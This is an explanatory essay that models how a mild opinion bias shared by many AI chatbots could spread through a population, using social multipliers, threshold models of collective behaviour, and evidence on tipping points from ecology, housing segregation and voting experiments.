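# Proportional or nonlinear? Forecasting the collective effects of mild biases shared by many AI systems

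## What would a proportional effect and a nonlinear effect look like?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini often lean slightly toward one side of a contested question. Because a few of these systems now serve a very large public, the same slight lean can push many people the same way. Forecasting the result requires understanding the systems, but also how much people absorb from an answer and how much they then pass on to each other.

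In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026), two researchers at the think tank Forethought, argue that small differences in how AI systems behave could have enormous effects once "aggregated across hundreds of millions of interactions". The plainest reading of "aggregated" is that the total effect equals the effect of one interaction multiplied by the number of interactions. This calculation rests on several assumptions, which are easier to see in a concrete case.

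Suppose 40% of a country's adults use the same chatbot, and it slightly favours a higher minimum wage. On a scale from 0 (wholly against) to 100 (wholly in favour), its answers average 5 points higher than an even-handed answer would. This consistent lean is the chatbot's bias, and it is mild, meaning small in any single interaction.

Suppose further that the lean persuades one user in a hundred to support the policy. Support rises by 1 percentage point among users and by 0.4 points among all adults, since the other 60% never see the answers. That 0.4-point rise is the direct effect, meaning the change in the people exposed to the bias before they influence anyone else. In a country of 250 million adults, it is a million people. Some of them will argue with relatives or post about wages online, and a few people who have never used the chatbot will change their minds as a result. The collective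 effect is the total change in the population, including the changes people cause in one another.

The 40% is close to actual usage. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that 44% use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. But not everyone who uses a chatbot asks it about the minimum wage, and only 13% of adults get news from chatbots. If only that 13% encountered the lean, the same rate of persuasion would give a direct effect of 0.13 points, about a third of the figure above.

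Simple addition is enough to reach a million people, so an "enormous" effect needs no unusual mechanism, but the small effects do have to add. *Not all effects are indispensable*, by Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, criticises psychologists for assuming this too easily. An effect that looks small in a study may grow in the world through repetition or by spreading from one person to the next. It may also shrink because people get used to a message, resist it, or gradually return to their earlier views. Many of the hundreds of millions of interactions come from the same people, and a user who asks about the minimum wage twenty times probably does not move twenty times as far as a user who asks once.

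### Shared biases fail to cancel, which is different from growing

With many systems instead of one chatbot, biases can cancel if some lean left and others lean right. Correlated biases point the same way across many copies or models, so they do not cancel when added up.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let s be the standard deviation of one system's bias, roughly its typical distance from the average, and let r be the correlation between the biases of any two systems. The sum of n biases has a variance of ns² from the systems taken singly, plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

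s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The formula is standard in statistics. The textbook chapter *Random Forests* uses it to explain why averaging the predictions of many similar decision trees helps only up to a point. As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but the first doesn't change.

If a million systems with s = 5 have independent biases (r = 0), the spread of their average is 5 divided by the square root of a million, or 0.005 points, so for practical purposes the biases cancel. If r = 0.25, the spread is 2.5 points, the same as for four independent systems, and adding another million systems would barely reduce it. Even a correlation of 0.01 leaves a spread of 0.5 points.

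A million is also far more than the number of separately trained systems people use, which is the relevant number because copies of one model share one bias. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) ranks ChatGPT first, Gemini second at 24% of adults, and Copilot third at 17%, with four other brands below them. Seven chatbots with evenly divided users and fully independent biases would still leave an average lean of about 1.9 points, or about 3.0 if the biases were correlated at r = 0.25.

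The formula describes the spread around any lean the systems share. If every developer's training data tilts answers 2 points in favour of the policy, averaging does not reduce that tilt, however many systems there are. Some evidence suggests that real systems share leans. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked models from five families to polish posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning, and found that the models mostly nudged the text in similar directions.

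The average of many correlated biases never has a wider spread than a single system's bias, so correlation alone is not amplification. In this example, the average has a spread of 2.5 points, compared with 5 for a single system, and perfect correlation would only raise it to 5. Correlation determines how large an average bias reaches the population, but not how the population responds, so strong correlation can occur without the bias growing.

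### Gain and the multiplier

Growth comes from people influencing one another. Suppose that each person whom the chatbot wins over goes on to win over, on average, half a person more. That half is the gain, written g: the further change that one unit of change produces through social influence in the next round. The direct effect of 0.4 points produces another 0.2, which produces 0.1, and so on. As a multiple of the direct effect, the total is

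1 + g + g² + g³ + …

which for g = 0.5 comes to 2. The collective effect is therefore 0.8 points. The ratio of the collective effect to the direct effect is the multiplier, and there is a short way to find it. Everything after the first term of the series is the whole series again, scaled down by g. So the multiplier M satisfies M = 1 + gM, which gives M = 1/(1 − g). With g = 0.9 the multiplier is 10, and the same chatbot moves the country by 4 points.

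A small change in the gain, g, affects the multiplier much more when g is already high. Raising g from 0.10 to 0.15 increases the multiplier from 1.11 to 1.18, too little for a forecaster to notice, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the multiplier from 10 to 20. A large effect from high gain also builds slowly, so an early measurement can miss most of it. At g = 0.5, the direct effect and three further rounds produce 94% of the eventual total, while at g = 0.9 it takes 21 further rounds to reach 90%.

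The formula breaks down at g = 1. Each round adds as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit, and 1/(1 − g) requires division by zero. Above 1 the results make no sense. For example, g = 1.5 gives a multiplier of −2, which would mean that a push in favour of the policy had turned the country against it. Shifts in real populations do have limits. *Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023), a glossary for research on tipping points, gives the example of an infection that passes from one person to four and from four to sixteen. The spread sustains itself until most people have caught the disease and too few are left to infect. The series has no such limit because it assumes that the gain stays the same in every round. Once g reaches 1, a forecaster can use the formula to predict that the shift will sustain itself, but not where it will stop.

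Economists have measured multipliers in several settings. *The Social Multiplier* (Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, 2002) derives the same expression for large groups and notes that big multipliers tend to occur only once the gain reaches about a third, where the formula gives 1.5. The paper studies roommates whom Dartmouth College had assigned at random. Influence on academic achievement was weak, but influence on membership of social groups was strong, with a multiplier of 1.4 on floors of eight students and 2.2 in dormitories of 28. The gain therefore differed considerably between behaviours, even among the same students.

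A larger experiment estimated both the direct and the collective effect of a mild push. On the day of the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook showed most of its adult American users a reminder to vote. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) compared these users with small control groups, matching 15 million users to public voting records. The message raised turnout by about 0.24 percentage points among the people assigned to receive it. They estimated that this added 90,000 voters, and that another 180,000 people voted because a close friend had received the message, so the total effect was 3 times the direct effect. For a similar message in 2010, the estimates were 60,000 and 280,000, which made the total nearly 6 times the direct effect.

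The Facebook result also shows why the gain should not be estimated from a single round. For every direct voter, two extra friends voted, an apparent gain of 2. If the gain had been 2 in every round, turnout would have risen to its ceiling, which did not happen. Presumably the influence faded beyond close friends. The ratio is also uncertain because it divides one noisy estimate by another (the 95% interval for the direct effect runs from 0.03 to 0.44 points).

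### Three shapes of response

An effect is proportional if doubling the push doubles the effect, whatever the constant of proportion. A multiplier of 10 is therefore as proportional as a multiplier of 1, though "ten times larger than expected" can sound like runaway change. For example, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated AI-edited posts on a real Twitter network and found that the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the "one-off bias", their term for the AI's effect on opinions before social influence starts. In the simplified version of the model that they solve exactly, this ratio depends on how stubborn people are and how heavily the AI edits, but not on how far the AI's position is from the public's. Doubling that distance therefore doubles the shift.

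A jump, unlike a proportional effect, is a large, self-sustaining shift that a small push sets off. In a paper that formally defines tipping points, Lamberson and Page describe a gradual change in one variable that leads to a discontinuous change in another. Here, a gradual change in the chatbot's lean would lead to a discontinuous change in public support for the policy.

The table compares plain addition, a multiplier and a jump for direct effects of different sizes. The last column uses a simple, invented rule in which the gain starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.125 for every point that support has already moved. The gain might rise like this if a view became easier to voice as more people held it.

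| Direct effect (points) | Plain addition | Multiplier (gain fixed at 0.5) | Jump (gain rises with the shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.21 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | does not settle nearby |

Under the invented rule, a direct effect of exactly 1 point moves support by 4 points, by which point the gain has risen to 1. If the direct effect is any larger, support keeps moving until something outside the rule stops it, such as a shortage of people left to persuade.

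The top row should worry a forecaster most. With a direct effect of 0.2 points, the multiplier gives 0.40 and the rising gain gives 0.42, a difference no opinion survey could detect. A population that will jump under a larger push can therefore look proportional while the push is small.

The shapes also differ in what happens after the developer removes the chatbot's lean. Suppose people hold their new views only because of the chatbot and each other. Under addition or a fixed multiplier, support then drifts back to where it began. Under the rising gain, it drifts back only if the developer acts before support has moved by more than 8 points. Beyond that, social influence alone keeps support moving, so the shift persists even after the developer fixes the chatbot. With a direct effect of 1.6 points, the shift exceeds 8 points after nine rounds of influence.

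Nonlinear effects can also level off. Anvari and colleagues cite a 1969 street experiment by Stanley Milgram and others, who had small crowds stand and stare up at an empty sky. Larger crowds drew more imitators, but increasing the crowd from five people to fifteen, the most they tried, made little difference. If chatbots work like that, doubling the push less than doubles the effect, and a proportional forecast is too high.

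### Where a forecast starts

Forecasters seldom have the measurements to tell which shape applies, so they have to start with a prior, the probability they give a claim before looking at evidence about the particular case. Suppose, for illustration, that one mild shared bias in twenty sets off a jump. A forecaster who then finds evidence that is four times as likely in populations about to jump as in others should raise the probability from 5% to about 17%. The prior matters a good deal, and Lenton and colleagues give some reason to keep it low, noting that only a small subset of amplifying feedbacks ever become strong enough to sustain themselves.

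Researchers point to three conditions that favour a jump. The first is similar thresholds, meaning that people or systems switch behaviour at about the same level of outside push plus participation by others. The second is weak damping, where damping is any response that pushes back against a shift. The third is a coordination payoff, a benefit from doing what others do, whatever the merits of the choice. All three describe the population and its surroundings, not the chatbot, so a forecaster who measured the 5-point lean perfectly still could not choose between the columns of the table.

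## Why expect roughly proportional effects by default?

A forecaster who cannot measure a population's thresholds, damping or coordination payoffs must still give a numerical estimate of the collective effect. The cautious choice is to multiply the direct effect by a modest factor and assume that doubling the bias doubles the effect. The case for this is partly mathematical and partly based on how often researchers who look for thresholds find them. These arguments are independent, and each fails under different conditions.

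### Small pushes on a smooth curve

Draw a graph with the size of the push along the bottom and the eventual shift up the side. If the curve is smooth, any short piece of it is nearly straight, so the effect of a small push is close to the push times the slope. In symbols, a push of size d has the effect

f′(0)d + ½f″(0)d² + …

where f′(0) is the slope at the starting point and f″(0) is the rate at which the slope changes. Halving the push halves the first term but cuts the second to a quarter. As pushes get smaller, the proportional part accounts for nearly all of the effect.

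The previous section's invented rule, in which the gain rises as support moves, is a good test because it contains a jump. Under that rule, a direct effect of d points moves support by 4(1 − √(1 − d)) points in total. This expands to 2d + d²/2 + …, so the slope at d = 0 is 2, which is the ordinary multiplier for the rule's starting gain of 0.5.

So the argument works even in a population that will jump, if the push is small compared with the distance left to the threshold. Under this rule, the straight-line forecast is about 5% too low when the push uses up a fifth of that distance, 15% too low when it uses up half, and only half the true shift when it uses up all of it.

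A bias that is mild in each interaction may not be small compared with the population's distance from the threshold, which depends on everything else that has acted on the population. Suppose a recession has already pushed the same population by 0.96 points. A chatbot that adds 0.02 points then moves support by 0.23 points, about 12 times the push. Another 0.02 points moves support by a further 0.57 points, about 28 times the push. Any push after that sets off a jump.

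*Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (Card, Mas and Rothstein, 2008) describes a housing market with the same combination of smooth change and a jump. In the model, each home goes to the higher bidder, and white families bid less once the minority share of the neighbourhood passes some level. While that share is below a critical value, a small rise in minority demand changes the mix only slightly. At the critical value, the stable mixed outcome disappears and the neighbourhood moves towards being entirely minority. Returning demand to its old level typically does not bring back the old mix.

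### A jump at an unknown place

Now suppose support stays flat until the push reaches some threshold, then jumps by 40 points. The forecaster knows only that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 50 points of push. A 1-point push then has a 2% chance of reaching it, so the expected effect is 2% of 40 points, or 0.8 points. A 2-point push has a 4% chance and an expected effect of 1.6 points. The expected effect is proportional to the push, even though the actual effect is always either 0 or 40 points.

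The mean shift of 0.8 points also never occurs. In 98 cases out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other two support moves by 40 points, so the standard deviation is 5.6 points, seven times the mean. For a single issue, "a 2% chance of a 40-point shift" is therefore a more useful forecast than "0.8 points". The difference matters less when forecasting the total effect on a hundred unrelated issues, each with its own hidden threshold, because about two of them should jump.

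The lack of any effect so far is less reassuring here than it might seem. If a threshold is certain to lie somewhere within 50 points of push, and the first 25 have produced nothing, it must lie in the remaining 25, and the next point has a 4% chance of reaching it. A forecaster who started with even odds that there was any threshold should still raise the chance for the next point from 1% to 1.3%.

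Moral philosophers have argued over the same calculation for decades, because it bears on whether one person's purchase or vote makes a difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds. The expected effect is one bird, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken as it sold. The crate size cancels out, so a shopper does not need to know it. Kagan treats overfishing the same way. A fish stock recovers from each extra catch until some unknown point, at which it crashes, so catching one more fish has a small chance of causing the crash.

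Parfit (1981) applied the idea to voting. On one estimate, a single vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, but the result affects everyone in the country. If the better candidate were worth $100 to each of 300 million people, a vote for that candidate would be worth $300 in expectation.

*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) replies that people usually know something about where the threshold is. Its example is a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning seems to imply that buying one T-shirt adds about one T-shirt in expectation, since the purchase might trigger the extra 5,000. But a customer who knows the sales record knows that this purchase will almost certainly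 not be the 18,001st. If monthly sales followed a normal distribution around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the expected effect would be less than a ten-millionth of a T-shirt.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar slack. Supermarkets throw meat away or sell it for dog food, and power stations do not respond when one household turns off its lights. Even a small amount of slack is enough if it is reliable. He thinks the chance of triggering an effect depends much more on how far the present position is from the threshold than on how many people are involved.

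In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) accept the T-shirt example but deny that the chicken market resembles it. They cite an estimate that a million extra purchases would lead farms to raise about 760,000 extra birds, an average of 0.76 per purchase. Even if production rises in large, uneven steps, a shopper doesn't know where total demand stands among those steps, so the expected effect of a purchase averages over them. In their example, a shopper expects national consumption of 9.6 billion chickens, with a standard deviation of 10 million, and the expected effect of one purchase is at least 0.68 birds, close to the average.

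Market data also count against the worry that changes in a shop's orders don't reach the farm. If only one change in a hundred got through, a million purchases would lose 99% of their effect too, but the data show that a million purchases matter. Purchases can also affect how many chickens are raised even when shops waste some of them. For example, a shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell still changes its order when its sales change.

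The two sides disagree more about how the chicken market works than about probability. Both calculate the expected effect of a small push by multiplying the size of the jump by the chance that the push reaches the threshold. The table shows this calculation for a 1-point push and a possible jump of 40 points.

| What the forecaster believes about the threshold | Chance that a 1-point push reaches it | Expected effect (points) |
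|---|---|---|
| Somewhere in the next 50 points | 2% | 0.8 |
| Even odds that there is none; otherwise somewhere in the next 50 points | 1% | 0.4 |
| Somewhere in the next 5 points | 20% | 8 |
| At least 10 points away | 0% | 0 |

In the first three rows, a slightly larger push would have a proportionally larger expected effect. But the expected effect per unit of push varies twentyfold across those rows, and it is zero in the last row. Not knowing the threshold is therefore a reason to expect proportionality, but we can't infer the size of the effect from it.

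A bias shared by many AI systems differs from a single purchase because it moves many people at once. In the earlier minimum-wage example, it directly moved a million people, so the better comparison is with the million extra chickens. Slack that would absorb one shopper's decision may not absorb an effect that large. Budolfson's point about distance still applies, though. If support for a policy has moved up and down by 2 points for twenty years without a runaway shift, the population has probably withstood pushes larger than 0.4 points, and a forecaster can put the threshold some way beyond those pushes.

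### How often do researchers find thresholds?

None of this shows how common jumps are. Ecologists have tried to count them on a larger scale than most researchers, because many environmental rules assume that an ecosystem can absorb pressure up to a threshold and changes abruptly beyond it. In *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change*, the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand recalls noticing as a young researcher that most of the experiments around him showed gradual responses.

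His team published a large test of the idea in 2020. They gathered published meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of many others, and divided them by type of pressure and response into 36 meta-analyses with 4,601 measured effects in total. The pressures included warming, fertiliser, fishing and changes in land use. Each effect compared a disturbed site with an undisturbed one, and the team also recorded how strong the disturbance was. Many of the experiments used pressures stronger than any yet seen in nature, which weakens the objection that the pressures were too weak to reach the thresholds.

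The team first checked whether stronger pressure changed the responses at all, and it did in 23 of the 36. They then looked for two signs of a threshold. The first was a sudden widening in the spread of responses, which should happen around a threshold because some sites will have crossed it and others will not. The spread changed significantly in eight cases, but in two of them it narrowed, and in three it widened only under the most extreme pressure. That left three that looked like thresholds: mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and the respiration of microbes under fertilisation. The second sign was responses falling into separate clusters, one for sites that had crossed the threshold and another for those that had not, but none of the 36 showed this.

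Gradual changes could still be large. In the pooled data, some ecosystems had changed more than fivefold even under the weakest pressures, and the typical response grew steadily as the pressure increased. The spread of responses widened markedly only in the top 3.5% of the pressure range, where the pressure was strong enough to transform the system completely.

These tests might have missed real thresholds. Hillebrand recalls that the paper's reviewers raised this concern, and that the team responded by simulating data in which they knew whether thresholds existed. They built nine scenarios, five of them with thresholds, and generated 1,000 artificial datasets at each level of noise. Without noise, the tests together distinguished thresholds from gradual changes. But co-author Julian Merder says in a University of Oldenburg press release that the thresholds became undetectable once the team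 added only moderate noise. The test for clusters lost all its power, and the test for a wider spread weakened quickly, except when every simulated system had the same threshold.

The estimated share of datasets with a real threshold depends heavily on how often the tests detect one. Suppose the tests wrongly flag 5% of datasets that have no threshold. If they catch 80% of real thresholds, then flagging three of 36 datasets suggests that about 4% have one. If they catch only 20%, the same result suggests 22%, and if they catch 10%, it suggests about two-thirds. A forecaster who takes three in 36 to mean that about 8% of datasets have a threshold is assuming a detection rate that nobody has measured in the real data.

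In a 2021 reply, another group of ecologists pointed to extensive experimental and observational evidence of abrupt shifts in particular ecosystems. They argued that pooled data could not overturn this evidence, because thresholds vary from place to place and can move over time. They also thought that knowing about a possible threshold encourages caution, even when nobody knows where it is.

Hillebrand's team agreed that thresholds exist but argued that a list of confirmed cases cannot show how common they are. Researchers who find an abrupt shift can publish it, while those who find no threshold often can't, so the known cases could be a small part of the total or nearly all of it. Most of the data in the 2020 study came from researchers who were not looking for thresholds, which reduces this bias. The same caution applies to famous examples of social tipping points, since few people write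 books about opinions that changed gradually.

The team deliberately left out studies of human societies, so their ecosystem count contains no direct evidence about them. Jumps should be more common in societies than among plants and plankton because people can see which way others are moving and may gain by moving with them. But people can also notice a shift and organise against it, which should make jumps rarer, and it is hard to say which effect is generally stronger. The statistical lesson applies to societies better than the percentage does, because data pooled from many countries, platforms or issues could easily hide thresholds that differ between them.

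The ecological experiments also included very strong pressures, while the question here is about mild ones. A mild pressure causes a jump only if a threshold is close enough for it to cross, so even a perfect count of thresholds would overstate how often mild pressures cause jumps.

### The same neighbourhoods, two answers

Residential segregation in the United States is a closer comparison, because residents react to one another's choices. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling described how a neighbourhood could change from almost entirely white to almost entirely nonwhite even if most white residents were happy to live in a mixed one. In his account, each white resident leaves when the white share falls below a personal limit. Each departure lowers the share further, which can lead the next least tolerant resident to leave, and so on. Researchers have since tested this account on the same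 census data and reached opposite conclusions.

Card and colleagues used about 40,000 census tracts, areas of roughly 4,000 people, in more than a hundred metropolitan areas. For each city, they looked for a tipping point, the minority share at which white population growth dropped most clearly. A search like this tends to find a break even in random data, so they located each tipping point with two-thirds of a city's tracts and measured the drop in the remaining third.

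Over the 1970s, white population growth was about 12 percentage points lower in tracts just beyond the tipping point than in tracts just below it, measured against the tract's initial population. The gap was about 14 points in the 1980s and 7 points in the 1990s. In a tract of 4,000 people, a 12-point gap means 480 fewer white residents. The tipping points averaged between 12% and 14% minority, and were higher in cities where white residents held more tolerant views. Not every city fitted the pattern. In Pittsburgh in the 1980s, white population growth varied smoothly with the minority share.

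Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, fitted one flexible curve to the change in neighbourhoods' white share between 1970 and 2000. White share fell most in the neighbourhoods that were whitest in 1970, whereas if Schelling's account were right, neighbourhoods above the tipping share would have stayed white while those below it lost their white residents. When Easterly let the curve's height vary across 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point. He suspected that the change came mainly from a general movement of white residents to the outer suburbs.

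Part of the disagreement is about what counts as tipping. Card and colleagues tested for a sudden change at a particular point. Easterly considers such a change necessary but not sufficient for tipping, because the classic account also predicts where neighbourhoods end up. In his example, three equal groups of white residents leave when the white share falls below 30%, 60% and 90% respectively. There are three tipping points, but crossing one causes only a limited shift because the more tolerant groups stay. Runaway tipping requires residents to have similar limits.

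The methods also affect the findings. Easterly's curve is a fourth-order polynomial, so it cannot contain a sharp break. It also has the same shape in every city, so breaks at 5% in one city and 20% in another would blur together, much as varied thresholds did in the ecological simulations. Card and colleagues, meanwhile, count a steep slope near the tipping point as tipping, so some of their breaks may be rapid but continuous changes.

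The pattern also varies in later work. Kollmann, Marsiglio and Suardi (2018) applied Card and colleagues' method to six cities in the 1930s and again from 1970 to 2010. They found that white flight from tipped neighbourhoods was largest in the 1970s, so the size of the break changed over time even within the same cities. *Segregation & Locus of Racial Change* (Davis, Easton and Thies, 2025) used the same census database to compare two versions of Schelling's theory, one predicting an abrupt change in racial composition at the edge of a cluster of similar neighbourhoods and the other a smooth change.

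In Easterly's data, the white share fell by at least 50 percentage points over thirty years in 3,965 of 41,321 neighbourhoods, or nearly 10%. This may be the most useful figure for a forecaster, because it counts large shifts whether or not they involved tipping. The nonwhite population of the areas studied nearly tripled over the same period. That was a very large push, and a mild one should presumably transform fewer neighbourhoods.

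### A starting probability

The chance that a mild shared bias sets off a jump is the chance that the population has a threshold multiplied by the chance that the bias pushes the population past it. The records above suggest rough limits on both probabilities but do not determine either.

A probability of 5% to 50% that a threshold exists seems defensible. The low end is close to the ecological count and assumes the tests were good at finding thresholds. The high end allows for poor tests, and for the possibility that Card and colleagues are right about most large American cities. In the earlier table, a 1-point push has a 2% chance of crossing an existing threshold if the threshold could be anywhere in the next 50 points, and a 20% chance if it must be in the next 5. Multiplying the low figures gives a 0.1% chance that the push crosses a threshold, and multiplying the high ones gives 10%.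 These figures are judgements, and someone who thinks opinions about wages behave very differently from coral reefs and housing markets could reasonably go outside them. Without further evidence, 1% or 2% is a sensible place to start. The previous section's illustrative figure of one in twenty is towards the top of the range.

The range is wide because the same evidence fits both rare thresholds and common ones hidden by noise, and because forecasters rarely know how close a population is to a threshold. Where the probability lies in that range can greatly change the expected effect. If the direct effect is 1 point and the gain is 0.5, the proportional effect is 2 points, which is the most likely outcome anywhere in the range. The possibility of a further 40-point jump adds 0.04 points to the expected effect if the jump has a 0.1% chance, 2 points (as much as the proportional effect) if it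 has a 5% chance, and 4 points if it has a 10% chance.

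## When does a small shared push make a whole population jump?

Similar thresholds and coordination payoffs both make it more likely that a population can jump. But they can also increase the push needed to trigger the jump, because people who follow one another closely stay put until enough others have moved. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how strongly people respond to each other and how close the population already is to jumping.

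### A crowd of a hundred people

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the best-known example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In it, 100 people are milling around a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join.

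If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody joins in because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter notes that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical.

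The example makes large populations look more delicate than they are. Replacing one person can stop the riot only because the crowd has one person at each threshold. Granovetter also supposes that crowds of 100 gather at random from a city where thresholds run evenly from 0% to 99%. About half of those crowds would produce one rioter or none, usually because nobody with a threshold of 0 turned up. A country of 250 million adults would have millions of people at each threshold, so replacing one of them would make no difference, and the outcome would depend on the overall distribution of thresholds.

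### The threshold equation

Let x be the share of the population taking some action, such as publicly backing a higher minimum wage. Let h be the outside push, J the weight people give to participation by others, and F(T) the share of people whose threshold is T or lower. A person acts when h + Jx reaches their threshold, so participation settles where

x = F(h + Jx)

With J = 1, a push of 0.05 affects a person as much as seeing another 5% of the population act. We can find where participation settles by starting with the current x and repeatedly replacing it with F(h + Jx) until it stops changing. Granovetter's riot is the case with no outside push and J = 1.

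The equation also gives the effect of a slightly larger push. Let f be the density of thresholds at the current level of h + Jx, which measures how many people are on the point of switching. If the push rises by a tiny amount dh and participation rises by dx, the total influence on each person rises by dh + J dx. Therefore

dx = f(dh + J dx), which gives dx/dh = f/(1 − Jf)

The numerator, f, is the direct effect of one unit of push. Dividing by 1 − Jf applies the multiplier from the first section, with Jf as the gain. The gain is high when many people are close to switching and pay a lot of attention to others. It changes as participation changes, because different people are then close to switching.

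### Two populations under the same push

Suppose J = 1 and thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.6 in a varied population and 0.3 in a population of similar people. Some people have thresholds below 0 and always act, and some have thresholds above 1 and never act, whatever others do.

With no push, the varied population settles at 50% participation, while the similar population can settle at about 8%. The table shows participation in both as the push rises in steps and then falls, with time to settle after each step.

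| Push | Varied population (spread 0.6) | Similar population (spread 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 54% | 11% |
| 0.04 | 58% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 95% |
| Back to 0 | 50% | 92% |
| −0.04 | 42% | 85% |
| −0.05 | 40% | 5% |

The varied population responds almost proportionally across the whole range of pushes. The similar population also responds roughly proportionally until the push reaches 0.048, when its participation is 22.5%, the gain has risen to 1, and the low outcome disappears.

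A forecaster who carefully measured both the direct effect and the gain at the start would wrongly expect the varied population to move further than the similar one. Before anyone reacts to anyone else, a push of 0.05 moves participation by 3.3 points in the varied population and by 2.8 points in the similar one. The gain at the start is also higher in the varied population, at 0.66 compared with 0.50.

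The jump also takes time to appear. If the push goes straight from 0 to 0.05, participation in the similar population reaches about 21% after 20 rounds of influence and 25% after 40. At its slowest, it rises by less than 0.2 percentage points a round, which looks like a population settling down. It passes half after about 60 rounds, during a ten-round climb from roughly a third to nearly 90%. A push of 0.06 would make the slow stretch much shorter. The length of a round depends on the behaviour and could range from seconds in a concert hall to years for decisions about having children.

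Participation stays high after the push is removed, falling only from 95% to 92%, because nearly everyone still sees enough others acting to carry on. Bringing it back down takes an opposing push of more than 0.048. If a chatbot's lean had caused the jump, only a comparable lean the other way would reverse it. This persistence can later help distinguish a jump from a large proportional effect.

### Similar thresholds make jumps possible but harder to start

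A normal distribution's density f is highest at the mean, where it is about 0.40 divided by the spread. With J = 1, the gain can therefore reach 1 only if the spread is below about 0.40. Above that critical spread, no push, however large, sets off a jump.

A population just above the critical spread can still move a long way. With a spread of exactly 0.40, a push of 0.05 raises participation from 50% to 83%. This isn't a jump, because participation would pass through every value in between if the push rose gradually, and it would return to 50% if the push ended.

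Below the critical spread, greater similarity makes the jump larger and also makes it harder to trigger:

| Spread of thresholds | Participation before any push | Push that sets off a jump | Participation after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 18% | 0.016 | 86% |
| 0.30 | 8% | 0.048 | 95% |
| 0.20 | 1% | 0.145 | nearly 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 0.286 | nearly 100% |

If almost everyone has a threshold near 0.5, hardly anyone has a low one, so a mild push moves almost nobody. In these examples, a mild bias is most dangerous when thresholds are just similar enough to produce a jump. Copies of one AI model may be far more alike than the people in any human population, so we discuss groups of AI agents separately later.

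Granovetter found the same thing from the other direction, by gradually widening the spread of thresholds in a crowd of 100 people. The thresholds were normally distributed with a mean of 25. As the spread increased to about 12.2, the number of rioters rose gradually to six. Just beyond that spread, it jumped to nearly 100. The crowd was already similar enough for a jump, and the wider spread added the people with low thresholds who were needed to start the riot.

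People also behave somewhat randomly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated Granovetter's crowd at the critical spread, drawing 100 crowds of 100 people. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. When people sometimes acted, or failed to act, by mistake, with an average error rate of 3%, all the riots reached everyone within about 25 rounds. In crowds of 1,000, this took about 10 rounds.

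In a large population, the threshold equation can account for this randomness. If a person's effective threshold varies a little from moment to moment, the crowd behaves as though its thresholds were more spread out. The errors in the simulation have the same effect as widening the spread from 12.2 to about 15, well past the point where the low outcome disappears. So randomness can start a jump when there are few instigators, but enough of it would widen the spread so much that jumps could no longer happen.

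### Rewards for matching others

The weight J rises when people benefit from doing what others do. They may enjoy fitting in, or the choice may work better when shared, as with a messaging app or a technical standard.

Suppose an action is worth v dollars to a person on its merits, and complete agreement with everyone else is worth m dollars. If a share x of people act, someone who joins them gets mx for matching, and someone who does not gets m(1 − x). Add an outside push worth p dollars, and acting pays when

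v + p + m(2x − 1) ≥ 0

Dividing by 2m and rearranging gives

p/2m + x ≥ 1/2 − v/2m

This is the threshold rule with J = 1. The right-hand side is the person's threshold, and its spread is the spread of v divided by 2m, so raising the reward for matching makes people's thresholds more alike. Whether a jump is possible depends only on how strongly people influence each other relative to how much they differ.

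If v averages zero, a jump becomes possible once the matching reward exceeds about 1.25 times the standard deviation of v. With a standard deviation of $12, that threshold is about $15. A reward of $10 produces the varied population from the earlier table, and a reward of $20 produces the similar one.

Doubling the matching reward from $10 to $20 makes the similar population capable of a jump, but it also halves the push from the bias, because the push is divided by 2m. A lean worth $1 to each person is a push of 0.05 when the reward is $10, but only 0.025 when it is $20. The similar population needs a push of 0.048 to jump, so with the $20 reward participation would rise only from 8% to about 12%.

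This protection depends on people having settled on an option. If half of them are acting when the reward rises to $20, that split is no longer stable. Participation will drift down to 8% or up to 92%, and a shared bias worth one cent is enough to determine which. A very small shared bias can therefore matter most while a convention is still forming, because it has no established choice to overcome.

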